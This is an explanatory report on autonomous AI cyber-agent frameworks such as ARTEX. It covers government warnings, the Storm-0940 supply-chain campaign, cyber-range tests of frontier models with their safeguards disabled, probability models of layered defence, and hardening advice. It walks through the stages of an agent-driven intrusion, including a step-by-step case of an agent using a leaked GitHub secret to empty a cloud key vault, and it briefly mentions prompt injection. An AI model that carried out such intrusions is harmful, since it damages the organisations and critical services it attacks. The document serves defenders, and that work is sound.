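# Detecting autonomous AI cyber-agents on networks and protecting critical infrastructure from them

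## What an autonomous cyber-agent is and how its intrusions unfold

An autonomous cyber-agent is an AI system that plans and carries out steps of a network intrusion, choosing each step from the result of the last. Its core is a large language model, the kind of AI that also runs chatbots. A surrounding program, the harness, gives the model tools, memory and instructions, so that what the model writes becomes a command that runs on a computer. Attackers need not build any of this themselves. They can download an agentic offensive framework, which is software that connects a language model to hacking tools so that agents can automate stages of an attack. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, names five of them: ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and CyberStrikeAI. (The alert has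 "super intelligence" where most people write "AI". Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, traced the term to a Trump administration executive order.)

Use of these frameworks rose sharply in the autumn of 2026. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). CISA has responded to "numerous" incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure such as power and water. But both agencies say that the attacks exploit old weaknesses and that the frameworks mainly add speed and scale. If the agencies are right, most established security measures still work against agents, provided those measures work quickly enough and leave few gaps.

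Automated attacks are decades old. A scripted scanner sends a fixed list of probes to every address and records the responses, but a person then has to read them and decide what to try. A worm breaks in and spreads without help, but only by a route its author chose in advance, so it stops where that route is closed. A chatbot may give useful advice on a break-in, but the person asking still has to type each command and carry the result back to the chat. In an agentic framework, which The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) calls "attack software with a planner", the operator only has to name a goal. The software works out the steps, carries them out with its tools and decides after each result what to try next. It can do this to many targets at the same time.

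When a server refuses a request, a simple scanner records the refusal and moves to the next item on its list, whereas an agent can read the error message, change the request and send it again. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) lists rapid reworking of failed requests as a common sign of agentic behaviour.

### How ARTEX works

Most of the warnings concern a framework called ARTEX. A developer using the pseudonym Autumn-27 published it on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026 as a tool for penetration testing, in which an organisation has specialists attack its own systems to find weaknesses. Cisco Talos, the threat-research group of the network company Cisco, describes the design in *ARTEX and beyond* (2026). An operator enters a target and an objective. A planner agent breaks the objective into tasks, and worker agents carry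 them out with security tools. The framework records assets, findings and progress in a shared graph of linked records, so that each worker can build on what the others find.

If the objective is a company's customer records, one worker might list the company's websites while another tests whether old leaked passwords still open an account. If one does, the account is added to the graph, and the next tasks can start from inside that account. The operator makes none of these intermediate decisions. Operators bring their own language model, and according to *I'm not going to remove the repository* (Cox, 2026), ARTEX can complete an entire hack in a few hours.

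The workers use ordinary tools. Talos found frameworks running free scanners that security staff use every day, along with services that attackers already rented: search engines that map the internet's exposed machines, collections of leaked credentials, and proxies that make traffic appear to come from home connections. The NCSC likewise judged that these tools give the agents no capability that a typical attacker lacked before. One case may be an exception. Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, cites an Amazon report that Chinese hackers used Cairn to find what may have been a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, while breaking into universities in Asia. Finding such flaws used to take rare skill. One possible case doesn't overturn that judgement about this autumn's attacks, but it suggests that the judgement may not hold for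 next year's.

The biggest difficulty ARTEX poses for defenders is that it runs on the attacker's server. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) points out that this leaves no ARTEX program to find on a victim's machine. The attack reaches the victim as traffic, sign-ins and commands. Malware may still turn up, because ARTEX accepts add-on tools, and Talos has seen operators run it alongside separate programs for controlling compromised machines.

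Other frameworks serve the same purpose but differ in how operators use them. PentAGI has a web page that shows the operator the attack chain as it develops. HexStrike plugs into existing AI applications, such as coding assistants. Hephaestus, another framework that Talos tracks, can be run entirely from the messaging app Telegram. The NCSC named several more and remarked that "different tools come and go", which is a reason for defenders not to design their defences around any one of them.

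### The stages of an intrusion and what a defender can see

Most large organisations monitor their networks through a security operations centre (SOC), a team that reviews and investigates alerts and starts the response. The team relies largely on two kinds of system. A SIEM (security information and event management system) collects logs from many sources and runs detection rules over them. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs on individual machines, where it records activity, raises alerts and can block a program or isolate the machine. Both originated in information technology (IT), which covers office computers, servers and cloud accounts. A utility or factory also has operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run pumps, turbines and switchgear, which is often monitored less closely.

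**Reconnaissance.** The agent first works out what the target exposes to the internet. The victim can't see some of this work, because the agent reads public sources. The FBI's notice mentions Certificate Transparency data, a public register of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. The register also lists many of an organisation's server names. When the agent contacts those servers directly, firewall and web-server logs show a burst of requests, often to many application programming interfaces (APIs, the entry points that programs use to communicate) in quick succession. On an internet-facing system, a burst alone proves little, because scanners of every sort send requests all day.

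**Entry.** An intruder gets in by exploiting a flaw in an exposed system or by signing in with a working credential. The FBI describes password spraying, in which the attacker tries a few likely passwords against many accounts to find one that works. No single account has enough failed sign-ins to lock, so the pattern appears only when someone compares the sign-in logs of all the accounts, which a SIEM is designed to do. Regular timing can also be a clue, such as the attempts exactly one second apart that The Hacker News mentions. If the intruder exploits a software flaw, the better evidence may come from EDR on the server, for instance when a web application suddenly starts a command prompt.

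**Credential theft.** Once inside, the intruder looks for passwords, keys and tokens that give access to more systems. Many of them belong to machine identities, the accounts and keys that software uses in place of a person. The FBI warns that attackers are taking these over because their activity blends into normal business. A defender might see a key being used from an unfamiliar address, or an application adding new credentials to itself. Timing can also help distinguish an agent from a human thief, who may wait days before using a stolen password. The FBI lists the use of newly discovered credentials among the signs of an agent.

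The next stage is **lateral movement**, in which the intruder spreads from the first compromised machine or account to others. This leaves traces inside the network, such as connections between machines that have no reason to communicate, accounts that appear within seconds, and sudden grants of administrator rights. CISA also tells defenders to watch for disabled security tools and to keep logs on a separate, protected platform so that an intruder cannot tamper with them. At a utility, an intrusion into office systems can cause physical problems at this stage if a path leads from IT into OT.

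**Exfiltration.** Finally, the intruder copies data out of the network. CISA advises comparing each system's outgoing traffic with what that system normally sends. If a database server that has only ever exchanged traffic with one application starts uploading gigabytes to an unknown host, that is a strong sign of exfiltration, but some of the data will have left by the time anyone reads the alert.

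The evidence that agents do all of this by themselves is weaker for the later stages. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) links six groups' use of the tool to reconnaissance, credential attacks and the exploitation of web applications, which are early stages. Talos's account is ambiguous. It reports having seen "full automation of the attack chain", but the same post describes autonomous lateral movement and exfiltration as a future development. Three weeks later, the FBI wrote that attackers use the frameworks to streamline phases "from reconnaissance through data exfiltration", which could mean anything from an unaided run to a person using the tool at several points. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the British account, in which some attacks caused downtime and others left a foothold for further activity by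 agents or humans. Defenders who detect an agent early in an intrusion should therefore be prepared for a person to carry out the later stages.

### From the first cases to the official warnings

Reports of attackers using such software go back to 2025. The Hacker News covered the abuse of HexStrike in September, and in November the AI company Anthropic disclosed GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that ran largely through its Claude model. Individual cases were still notable then. In 2026, a capable framework became free to anyone, and many groups started using it at once.

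ARTEX came out in July, and the FBI has traced malicious use of it back to at least August. The wave of attacks first appeared in Asia in September, according to *La vague de l’AI agentique offensive s’étend* (Marchive, 2026). The same month, Canada's cyber agency warned that attackers were using AI to find and attack industrial control systems exposed to the internet, in a campaign that affected energy, water, chemical and food businesses, among others. On 8 October, after reports of abuse, the developer took ARTEX off GitHub and made the project closed source. By then, others had copied it more than 12,000 times, as the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) reports in *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks*.

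By the time of the takedown, security companies had tied ARTEX to state-aligned intrusions. Microsoft announced on 21 October that Storm-0940, its name for a group aligned with the Chinese state, had used ARTEX in a supply-chain attack. The security company CrowdStrike linked the tool to a second China-based group, which had targeted more than 200 organisations but planted malware at only nine of them.

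Then came the government warnings:

- **25 October:** the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat bulletin* (2026) describes agentic AI as a way to run attacks "on an industrial scale".
- **13 November:** the FBI issues its first alert on ARTEX.
- **21 November:** Canada publishes its longer advisory, and reports months of activity against Canadian organisations from servers running ARTEX.
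- **24 November:** Britain follows with the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). A further British post, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), concerns the progress of the most advanced models.
- **1 December:** CISA confirms incidents in the United States. On the same day The Straits Times' *Canada detects AI-enabled cyber intrusion, may take public websites offline* (2026) reports unauthorised activity on the Canadian government's own networks, apparently with AI-enabled tools.
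- **5 December:** the FBI widens its warning from ARTEX to the whole class of frameworks.

The damage behind these warnings is hard to estimate. CISA's alert gives no count and does not separate attempts from successful break-ins. Greig reports that incident-response firms, which investigate breaches for victims, told Reuters they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the past month than a year earlier. That increase is large, but it covers breaches of every kind. Skinner noted that officials attributed most of a series of US government outages that autumn to technical faults rather than attacks.

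### Counting the frameworks in circulation

Operators control the ARTEX framework through a web console, which many leave exposed to the internet. Every build uses the same browser icon, so researchers can count exposed consoles by searching for it. The security company Intezer did this with data from 1 June to 24 November and found 8,427 exposed consoles, according to results published by The Hacker News. Of these, 7,596 first appeared after the code was taken down from GitHub. New consoles rose from fewer than 10 a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week after the takedown.

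Removing the original did not stop ARTEX from spreading. An English translation appeared on GitHub the same day, and by late November people had copied that version more than 6,900 times. The takedown did not necessarily backfire, because Microsoft and CrowdStrike also made ARTEX famous in October, and the publicity alone would have attracted both attackers and curious people.

Other counts are lower. Lake (2026), in *ARTEX*, reported 1,465 hosts with exposed instances in early November, based on scans by the internet-mapping company Censys. Much of the difference probably comes from method. Intezer counted consoles over almost six months, and half of them were reachable for eight days or less, so most would be gone on any given day. Talos found more than 700 reachable PentAGI consoles.

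These figures are best read as a measure of how available the software is, not as a count of attackers. Many consoles belong to researchers studying the tool and to red teams, the specialists who attack an organisation with its permission. Intezer also counted by internet address, so a console that moves to a new server appears twice. But the figures are just as likely to undercount attackers, because a careful attacker would hide the console.

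### How autonomous the attacks are

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security wrote in its October bulletin that "cyber attacks are not yet fully autonomous". It said people still choose the targets, set the objectives and oversee the operation, while machines take over more of the work between those decisions. The Hacker News found the same in the campaigns documented by December.

Autonomy is a matter of degree, and a practical way to measure it is by how much the software does between one human decision and the next. A chatbot offers one suggestion, while a tool that automates password testing carries out one stage of the attack. A framework such as ARTEX links stages together, so the operator may state an objective and come back hours later to see how far the agents got. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) reports that this shift from basic prompting to agentic workflows had begun among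 the more forward-leaning attackers by September. The most autonomous software would also choose its own victims and purposes, but the agencies do not report having seen that.

Human supervision does little to protect the victim. The operator makes most decisions before the attack starts, when the defender has nothing to observe, and the attack then runs at the speed of software. Supervising agents also takes less skill than hacking. Greig quotes the FBI as saying that ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets simultaneously. Even if the defender blocks the agents, the operator may take over manually.

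Today's agents try everything quickly, and the British NCSC and the Canadian centre both say this makes their activity noisy enough to detect, although the Canadian centre adds that detecting it takes sophisticated defenders. But the NCSC warns that future frameworks may prioritize stealth, and the Canadian centre thinks AI-enabled attacks will likely become more targeted and harder to detect as the technology improves.

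## How fast and how reliable the defence has to be

Today's agents may be noisy enough to detect, but an alert only helps if someone acts on it in time. The condition is easy to state:

> time to detect + time to decide + time to contain < the attacker's time to the objective

Both sides of the comparison start at the intruder's first action against the network. Detection ends when an alert fires, and the decision ends when a person or a program chooses a response. Containment lasts until the intruder can no longer act, for instance because the defenders have revoked the stolen keys and isolated the affected machines. The intruder's objective depends on the victim. It may be patient records at a hospital or the pump controls at a water company. A cautious defender measures the intruder's time only up to the first event that is hard to undo. This is often when the intruder gains administrator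 rights and can create new accounts or switch off the alarms.

In an invented example, a security team's alert fires after 20 minutes and then waits 90 minutes in a queue. An analyst needs 40 minutes to investigate and get a manager's approval, and an engineer needs 45 minutes to revoke the credentials. The total is 195 minutes, which is fast enough to stop an intruder who takes two days but 15 minutes too slow for one who takes three hours. Better detection would save at most 20 minutes, about a tenth of the total. Most of the remaining time is spent waiting in the queue or getting approval, which is the main argument for automatic response.

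### The Storm-0940 campaign

The three hours come from a real case described in Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026), in which the Chinese state-aligned group Storm-0940 used ARTEX to speed up an attack through ConnectWise. ConnectWise sells software to the IT contractors who look after other companies' systems. In a supply-chain attack like this one, the intruder compromises a supplier and uses the supplier's access to reach its customers.

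ConnectWise's Cloud Backup application copies customers' email and files out of Microsoft 365, so it has standing permission to read them. Storm-0940 obtained the application's credential and tried it on more than 2,250 tenants, Microsoft's term for its customers' separate cloud environments. According to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*, the group gained privileged access in some attacks less than three hours after the initial targeting.

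Tom's Hardware reports that "some" attacks took under three hours, while Focused Hunts' *Storm-0940* (2026), a guide to searching logs for traces of the campaign, gives that time for "many" organisations. Neither source presents it as an average. *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI* (Burke, 2026) reports that Microsoft did not disclose how many of the 2,250 attempts worked. The security company Huntress told Burke that it saw sign-in activity in more than 1,000 tenants and that over 300 sign-ins appeared to succeed. In some of those 300, the application wasn't installed, so the sign-in gave the group nothing.

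The most quoted number in the case is 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute, but reports disagree about what it measures. Burke applies it to the attempts to enter tenants with the stolen credential. Antipov (2026), in *Трёх часов хватило до захвата облака. Microsoft раскрыла операцию Storm-0940*, applies it to a separate round of password guessing, and Rojas (2026), in *A password spray hit 2,250 Microsoft 365 tenants*, applies it to both. Password guessing seems the likelier source of the number, because IntelFusions' *Stolen ConnectWise backup credential opens 162 M365 tenants* (2026) relays Huntress's finding that the intruder moved through tenants a few seconds apart. That is a few dozen tenants a minute at most.

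If so, the headline number measures the part of the campaign that failed. From 10 to 14 October the group guessed at the passwords of 327 accounts in eight organisations, failing more than 151,000 times and never getting in. Rojas reports that account lockouts made up nearly 98% of this activity. Lockouts are an old and simple defence, and they stopped the fastest part of the attack without a human decision. But the stolen credential needed no guessing, and the defence against it depended on people.

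Those people took about two days:

- **13–14 October:** an internet address guesses passwords at four law firms and locks two accounts.
- **15 October, 03:44 UTC:** in one customer's tenant, a ConnectWise application gives itself an administrator role.
- **15 October, 06:13 to 08:34 UTC:** the address from the law-firm attempts works its way through customer tenants with the stolen credential.
- **16 October:** ConnectWise detects the breach, according to McCallion (2026), in *ConnectWise breach*.
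- **17 October:** ConnectWise disables the compromised connections and suspends three services.

Detection came at least 20 hours after the first known escalation, and the shutdown at least 44 hours after it, but the attack could reach privileged access in under three hours. The noisy guessing at the law firms came more than a day before the escalation. If someone had connected that address to the ConnectWise application in time, the defenders would have had a real chance of meeting the condition.

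ConnectWise's chief technology officer, David Raissipour, says in Kovar (2026), *ConnectWise CTO*, that the shutdown affected more than 2,300 of the company's partners, and Cloud Backup did not return until 28 October. A company that faces an outage of that size will want to be sure before it acts, which takes time. Raissipour also says that signals that used to build up over hours now come in "microbursts of seconds", too fast for people who review logs.

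The shutdown did not complete containment either, because in several tenants the group had added its own keys and permissions, which keep working after the customer disables the ConnectWise application. Each affected customer therefore has its own containment time, which runs until someone finds and removes the last of those keys.

It is less certain how much of the speed came from AI. Microsoft attributes the acceleration to ARTEX. Huntress' *AI, Scripts, Operator* says its data is consistent with that account, but describes the activity as scripted tooling steered by an operator. An ordinary script can try one credential on a long list of tenants as quickly as an agent can. An agent's advantage should appear after sign-in, when the attacker has to work out the next step for each tenant.

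### Attack times in simulated networks

Real cases rarely show how much the software did alone. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, avoids this problem by testing advanced models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a small corporate network. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

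In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit.

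Mythos Preview could not finish AISI's industrial range, "Cooling Tower". It got stuck in the office-network part and never properly reached the industrial controls, so the result doesn't show whether it could attack them. A later version may have got further. According to tokenfeed's *an ai just passed every cyberattack test britain could design*, that version finished the industrial range in three of ten attempts and the corporate one in six. The site is obscure, so the claim needs better confirmation.

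The April results showed little about well-run networks, because AISI had deliberately put weaknesses into The Last Ones. Its newest range, Zero Energy, has no planted attack route. It simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separately administered Windows networks for its corporate, management and research systems. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's NCSC helped review the design. The protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators and software on each machine that blocks known attacks. The agent starts with a connection to the network but no credentials, and has to take administrative control of the research systems.

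On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had solved the Zero Energy cyber range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per solution, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and $168. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Antipov (2026), *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI*.

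No security team was watching. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI investigated alerts or threw the intruder out. So 15.4 hours is the time GPT-6.2 Astra needs when nobody interferes, and an attacker who has to avoid attention would probably go more slowly. Several other conditions also favoured the models:

- AISI had disabled their safeguards, which in public use should refuse such requests.
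- A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off, because it did not work well in the simulation.
- A router misconfiguration let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

Other conditions made the test harder for the agents. AISI says that a larger budget, a better harness or a human steering the agent could improve the results. The simulated network also lacked the forgotten old systems that make real networks easier to enter.

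Storm-0940 needed less than three hours in real organisations, while the best model in Zero Energy needed at least five in a simulation. Storm-0940 began with a credential that customers' systems already trusted, and the models began with none. An attacker's starting access can matter as much as its skill. A defender with strong internal barriers might plan for an intrusion of five to fifteen hours, but should plan for far less wherever a single stolen key gives access to privileged systems. The longer figure is also falling, by almost two thirds between one OpenAI model and its successor.

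### Lohn's model of many attackers

When a run costs $168, an attacker who fails can easily try again, or try a few hundred other organisations. The defence then has to work nearly every time, and a defender can't tell whether it will by comparing average speeds. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) treats this as a problem of probability.

The paper also expresses the timing condition as a probability. It assumes that an attacker must get past n defences in turn, each taking time τ to overcome, while defenders find and remove intruders at a constant average rate λ. The probability that a single attack gets through is then e^(−λτn). The defences therefore only need to delay the attacker long enough for the defenders to find and remove it.

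Suppose the whole attack takes three hours, as in the fastest Storm-0940 cases. If the defenders take three hours on average to find and remove an intruder, then by the formula, the attacker has a 37% chance of finishing first. If they average one hour, the chance is 5%, and reducing it to one in a thousand requires an average of about 26 minutes. Defenders need to be much faster than the attacker on average, because response times vary and breaches happen when the response is slow.

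If attack and defence both speed up tenfold, the odds that a single attack succeeds stay the same, but the attacker can fit ten times as many attacks into a month. Lohn also points out that AI can't accelerate everything. Network bandwidth still limits how fast files can be copied, and defenders can slow an intruder by throttling transfers or requiring human approval for risky actions.

The paper also models attackers that learn. Each attempt on a defence succeeds with probability p. Once an attempt succeeds, the attacker knows how to beat that defence and can do so for the rest of the campaign. Defenders notice each failed attempt with probability d. The attacker fails (1 − p)/p times per defence on average, so Lohn gives the chance of getting past all n defences unnoticed as (1 − d)^(n(1 − p)/p).

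Several assumptions stand behind that formula:

- All the defences are equally hard, and every attempt has the same chance of detection. Lohn shows that using averages like this makes the defence look weaker than it is.
- When the defenders notice an attacker, they remove it completely and repair everything it broke.
- Attackers don't tell one another what they have learned.
- A repair made because of one attacker does nothing to stop the others. This is pessimistic, since a patched flaw is closed to everyone.

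Lohn's example has 100,000 separate attackers and 15 defences. Each defence takes 20 attempts on average to break, and the defenders notice 5% of attempts. The chance that at least one attacker gets through is below 5%. Doubling the number of attackers would roughly double that risk. Doubling the number of defences, the attempts needed per defence or the detection rate would instead cut it to about one in a hundred million. Modest improvements to the defences can therefore make up for an enormous increase in attacks.

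### A simpler illustration

A smaller calculation shows where this leverage comes from. It is an illustration, with invented numbers, and not an estimate for any real network. An attacker faces one layer of defence, and each try can end in three ways. The try succeeds with probability p, or it fails and the defenders catch the attacker, with probability (1 − p)d, or it fails unnoticed and the attacker tries again. Unnoticed failures only postpone the result, so the layer falls with probability

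> p / (p + (1 − p)d)

Suppose each attempt to breach a layer succeeds one time in ten. If the defenders catch 1% of failed attempts, the attacker breaches a single layer 92% of the time and all five layers of a network 65% of the time. If they catch 10%, the attacker still breaches a single layer 53% of the time, but all five only 4% of the time.

| Failed tries caught | One layer falls | Five layers fall | Ten layers fall |
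|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 65% | 42% |
| 5% | 69% | 16% | 2% |
| 10% | 53% | 4% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 36% | 0.6% | 0.003% |

A detector that misses nine out of ten failed attempts can still be very useful, because a persistent attacker fails so often. If it detects only 1% of them, doubling the number of layers still leaves the attacker a 42% chance of success. Extra layers therefore add much more protection when the defender is more likely to detect failed attempts.

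Lohn's example understates the chance of a breach because his formula uses the average number of failures, as if every attacker had average luck. Some attackers break a layer in their first few tries and leave few failures to notice, and among 100,000 attackers, a few will be lucky at nearly every layer. With Lohn's own figures, the formula above, which allows for luck, gives about a 99% chance of at least one breach, rather than under 5%.

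Lohn's main conclusion still holds, although his numbers change. Raising the number of defences from 15 to 22 brings the risk back under 5%, and doubling the detection rate instead cuts it to about 1%. Seven more layers is still a small addition for holding off 100,000 attackers, but it isn't trivial, and Lohn warns that every added defence can cost money and get in the way of people's work.

### When attempts and layers are not independent

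All of this arithmetic assumes that each attempt is independent. Lohn notes that this isn't true of worms and botnets, because their copies all use the same technique and so tend to succeed or fail together against a given target. AI agents are supposed to be different because they can vary their approach.

The Zero Energy results suggest that luck may have had little effect on whether a run succeeded. The two newer models succeeded in all 23 completed runs and the older model succeeded in none, so the outcome depended on which model was running. If luck had played a large part, at least some runs would have had the opposite result. Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in three out of ten runs, so luck probably matters more when a task is close to the limit of what a model can do.

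The risk depends heavily on whether attempts are independent. If 1,000 independent attempts each have a 1% chance of success, a breach is practically certain. If all 1,000 come from copies of one agent, and the copies either all succeed or all fail, the chance of a breach is still 1%. This helps the defender until someone releases a better model. The new agents can then succeed on every attempt against a network that has withstood thousands, and against every other network with the same set-up. A long record of blocked attacks is therefore weak evidence that a network will withstand the next generation of agents.

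Layers can fail together too. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) presents another model of layered defence that multiplies the layers' miss rates, which is correct only if the layers fail independently. The ConnectWise credential violated that assumption because it worked without a user, a device or a second sign-in check. Every defence that depended on those was irrelevant at once, in every tenant that had approved the application.

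In the earlier example, an attacker gets through all five layers 4% of the time. If one intrusion in twenty starts with a key that bypasses every layer, the attacker's overall chance rises to about 9%. Five more layers would lower it only to about 5%, and no number of further layers would bring it below that. Removing the key's excess permissions would do more good.

The last weak assumption is that defenders who notice an attacker also remove it. Nearly all of Storm-0940's password guesses ran into account lockouts, but the victims had no access to the group's server, and the campaign continued by another route. In the illustration, a failed try should count as caught only if the defenders shut the attacker out before the next try. With a one-in-ten chance of success per try, getting through five layers takes 50 tries on average, or 50 minutes at one try a minute. The security team with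 the 90-minute queue needs almost three hours after an alert, so it would usually lose even if the first failed try set off the alarm.

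## Reducing what an agent can reach: exposed systems, credentials and network boundaries

A team that needs three hours to respond can still limit the damage if the intruder finds little to attack. Hardening means removing weaknesses and unnecessary access in advance. It works even when nobody notices the intruder, because an agent can't break into a server that it can't reach. CISA's alert recommends taking systems off the internet, patching software, strengthening sign-ins, cutting permissions and dividing the network. Apart from patching, which is a separate subject, most organisations would benefit from taking these steps in that order, since a system that is off the internet has no public sign-in page to defend. But the best-documented intrusions of the autumn came through machine identities, which stronger sign-ins for people don't protect. An organisation that runs mostly on cloud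 applications might therefore cut permissions first.

### Systems exposed to the internet

Taking a system off the internet blocks an intrusion at the reconnaissance and entry stages. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) warns that ARTEX excels at finding and exploiting systems that get little security attention, such as supplier portals, the servers behind mobile apps, sales tools and old applications. An agent can test all of these at once, while a human intruder with a week would probably start with the main website and never get to most of them.

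Suppose a company has 50 exposed systems and each has a 2% chance of having an exploitable weakness (these numbers are invented). A person who tests five of them has about a 10% chance of getting in, while an agent that tests all 50 has a 64% chance. If the company removes half of the systems, the agent's chance falls to 40%. The person can still test five, so their chance stays at 10%, and the removal helps far more against the agent.

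Hiding a system works less well than removing it. The FBI saw ARTEX send more than 500 requests to guess the names of web directories, so leaving an address unlinked offers little protection.

An organisation has to know which of its systems are exposed before it can remove them. The FBI's *Decide Before the Warning Arrives*, a December 2026 guide for defenders, recommends that organisations scan their own internet addresses and domain names from outside, then check the results for systems missing from their inventory or from the list their security provider has agreed to monitor. CISA runs such scans free for US government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.

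Some systems have to stay reachable. The FBI advises allowing access to cloud consoles, backup platforms and other administrative interfaces only from trusted networks or over private connections. Each system that stays reachable also needs an owner. Todd's *FBI ARTEX Alert* quotes Collin Hogue-Spears of the software-security company Black Duck, who points out that no vendor will issue a patch for a password that a company's own programmers wrote into its code. He argues that flaws in a partner portal will go unfixed if nobody can say who owns it.

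### Stronger sign-ins

Multifactor authentication (MFA) requires something beyond a password, often a code from a phone. A fake sign-in page can pass that code to the real site within seconds. Phishing-resistant MFA uses a security key or passkey instead, so the user has no code to type into a fake page. The user's device answers a challenge from the site with a cryptographic signature that is valid only for the genuine web address.

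Multi-factor authentication (MFA) blocks entry with guessed, bought or leaked passwords, and it hinders lateral movement if internal systems require it too. It matters more when an attacker can try more accounts. If one account in 10,000 has a password on the attacker's short list, an agent that tries a million accounts will find about 100 working passwords with little effort. If every account requires MFA, the agent can't log in with those passwords alone.

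MFA has to cover every account and every way of signing in. Older mail protocols and other legacy methods accept a password alone, so an attacker can get round MFA if even one is still enabled. This is why CISA tells organisations to eliminate legacy authentication as they adopt stronger MFA.

MFA also does not help against weaknesses that let an attacker bypass the sign-in page. The FBI's November alert lists several, including web APIs that require no authentication and administrator passwords in code that a site sends to every visitor's browser. MFA cannot protect most machine identities either, because nobody is present to touch a security key when, for example, a backup program runs at 3 a.m.

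### Permissions and machine identities

Least privilege means giving each account only the permissions it needs. This makes a stolen credential less useful for lateral movement and exfiltration, though it doesn't keep an intruder out. Excess permissions used to be somewhat safer if an intruder was unlikely to discover them. But according to the same FBI alert, ARTEX agents used checks that took less than a second each to work out what stolen cloud credentials could do. Some of these checks were dry runs, which test whether the cloud would allow an action without carrying it out.

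The rule is hardest to apply to machine identities. An application's account, unlike an employee's, may have no obvious owner and no date when it should be closed. Several servers may hold copies of its key, so replacing the key can break a service, and teams put it off. Developers also grant broad permissions to get a program working and then forget to reduce them. The number of keys is also growing. GitGuardian, which sells tools for detecting leaked credentials, counted 1.27 million exposed credentials for AI services in public code in one year, an increase of 81%.

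A company's own AI assistants also have machine identities, and outsiders can manipulate the assistants through prompt injection, which is text written to change what a model does. The FBI says any internal system that reads untrusted outside material, such as emails or invoices, should need a person's approval before it makes payments or changes records or settings.

### From a key on GitHub to a cloud vault

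Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) shows how much an agent can do with one leaked machine credential. Attackers used ARTEX to search GitHub for client secrets, which act as passwords for applications. Programmers sometimes paste a secret into their code during testing and then publish the code by mistake.

Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) gives the sequence in one case:

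1. The agent searched public code on GitHub and found an application's client secret.
2. It used the secret to sign in to Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, as that application.
3. It requested data from Azure Key Vault, a cloud store for passwords and keys. A batch of requests failed because they specified the wrong version of the API.
4. About 28 seconds later, the agent succeeded with the correct version.

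Data began to leave the vault five minutes after the search started, without human help. Theft from a vault is particularly harmful because the keys inside usually open other systems. Jones (2026), in *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets*, reports that sign-ins with exposed credentials began on 28 October, all from a single internet address. In one case the attackers also took data from storage accounts and abused the victim's Azure AI services.

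For hardening, the 28 seconds matter as much as the five minutes. A wrong API version doesn't deny access to anyone who corrects it, though a person might have spent half an hour reading documentation to do so. Defences that only make an attack inconvenient lose much of their value against an agent, but defences that refuse access do not.

An agent also needs no special software to find the secret. GitGuardian, which sponsored the Help Net Security article, catalogued about 45 agentic attack frameworks and found that only four came with a secrets scanner connected to the agent. Its researchers tested a version of ARTEX without a scanner on a simulated project containing nine credentials, some in old versions of files and on side branches. They concluded that general abilities, such as running commands and fetching web pages, were enough.

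### Defences against a leaked key

Secret scanning might have prevented the leak. It searches code for text that looks like a credential, and GitHub's push protection blocks an upload that contains one. Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) measured how well this works. In July 2026 the company, which makes a scanner itself, tested the credentials in its August 2025 snapshot of 224 million public projects and found that 543,699 still worked. Half of those had been public for more than two years, and the oldest dated from 2009.

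Push protection roughly halved how often the credentials it recognises reached public code. But 51.8% of the working credentials were of kinds it doesn't recognise. The real total is probably higher, because the snapshot left out old versions of files, where a secret remains readable after a programmer deletes it from the current version.

Scanning can find a leaked key, but someone still has to revoke it. GitGuardian found that 64% of the secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 were still unrevoked in January 2026. Both companies profit from concern about leaks, but their findings agree, and the keys in Microsoft's report also still worked. Scanning would have stopped that attack only if it had detected the secret and the owner had revoked it before the agent's search.

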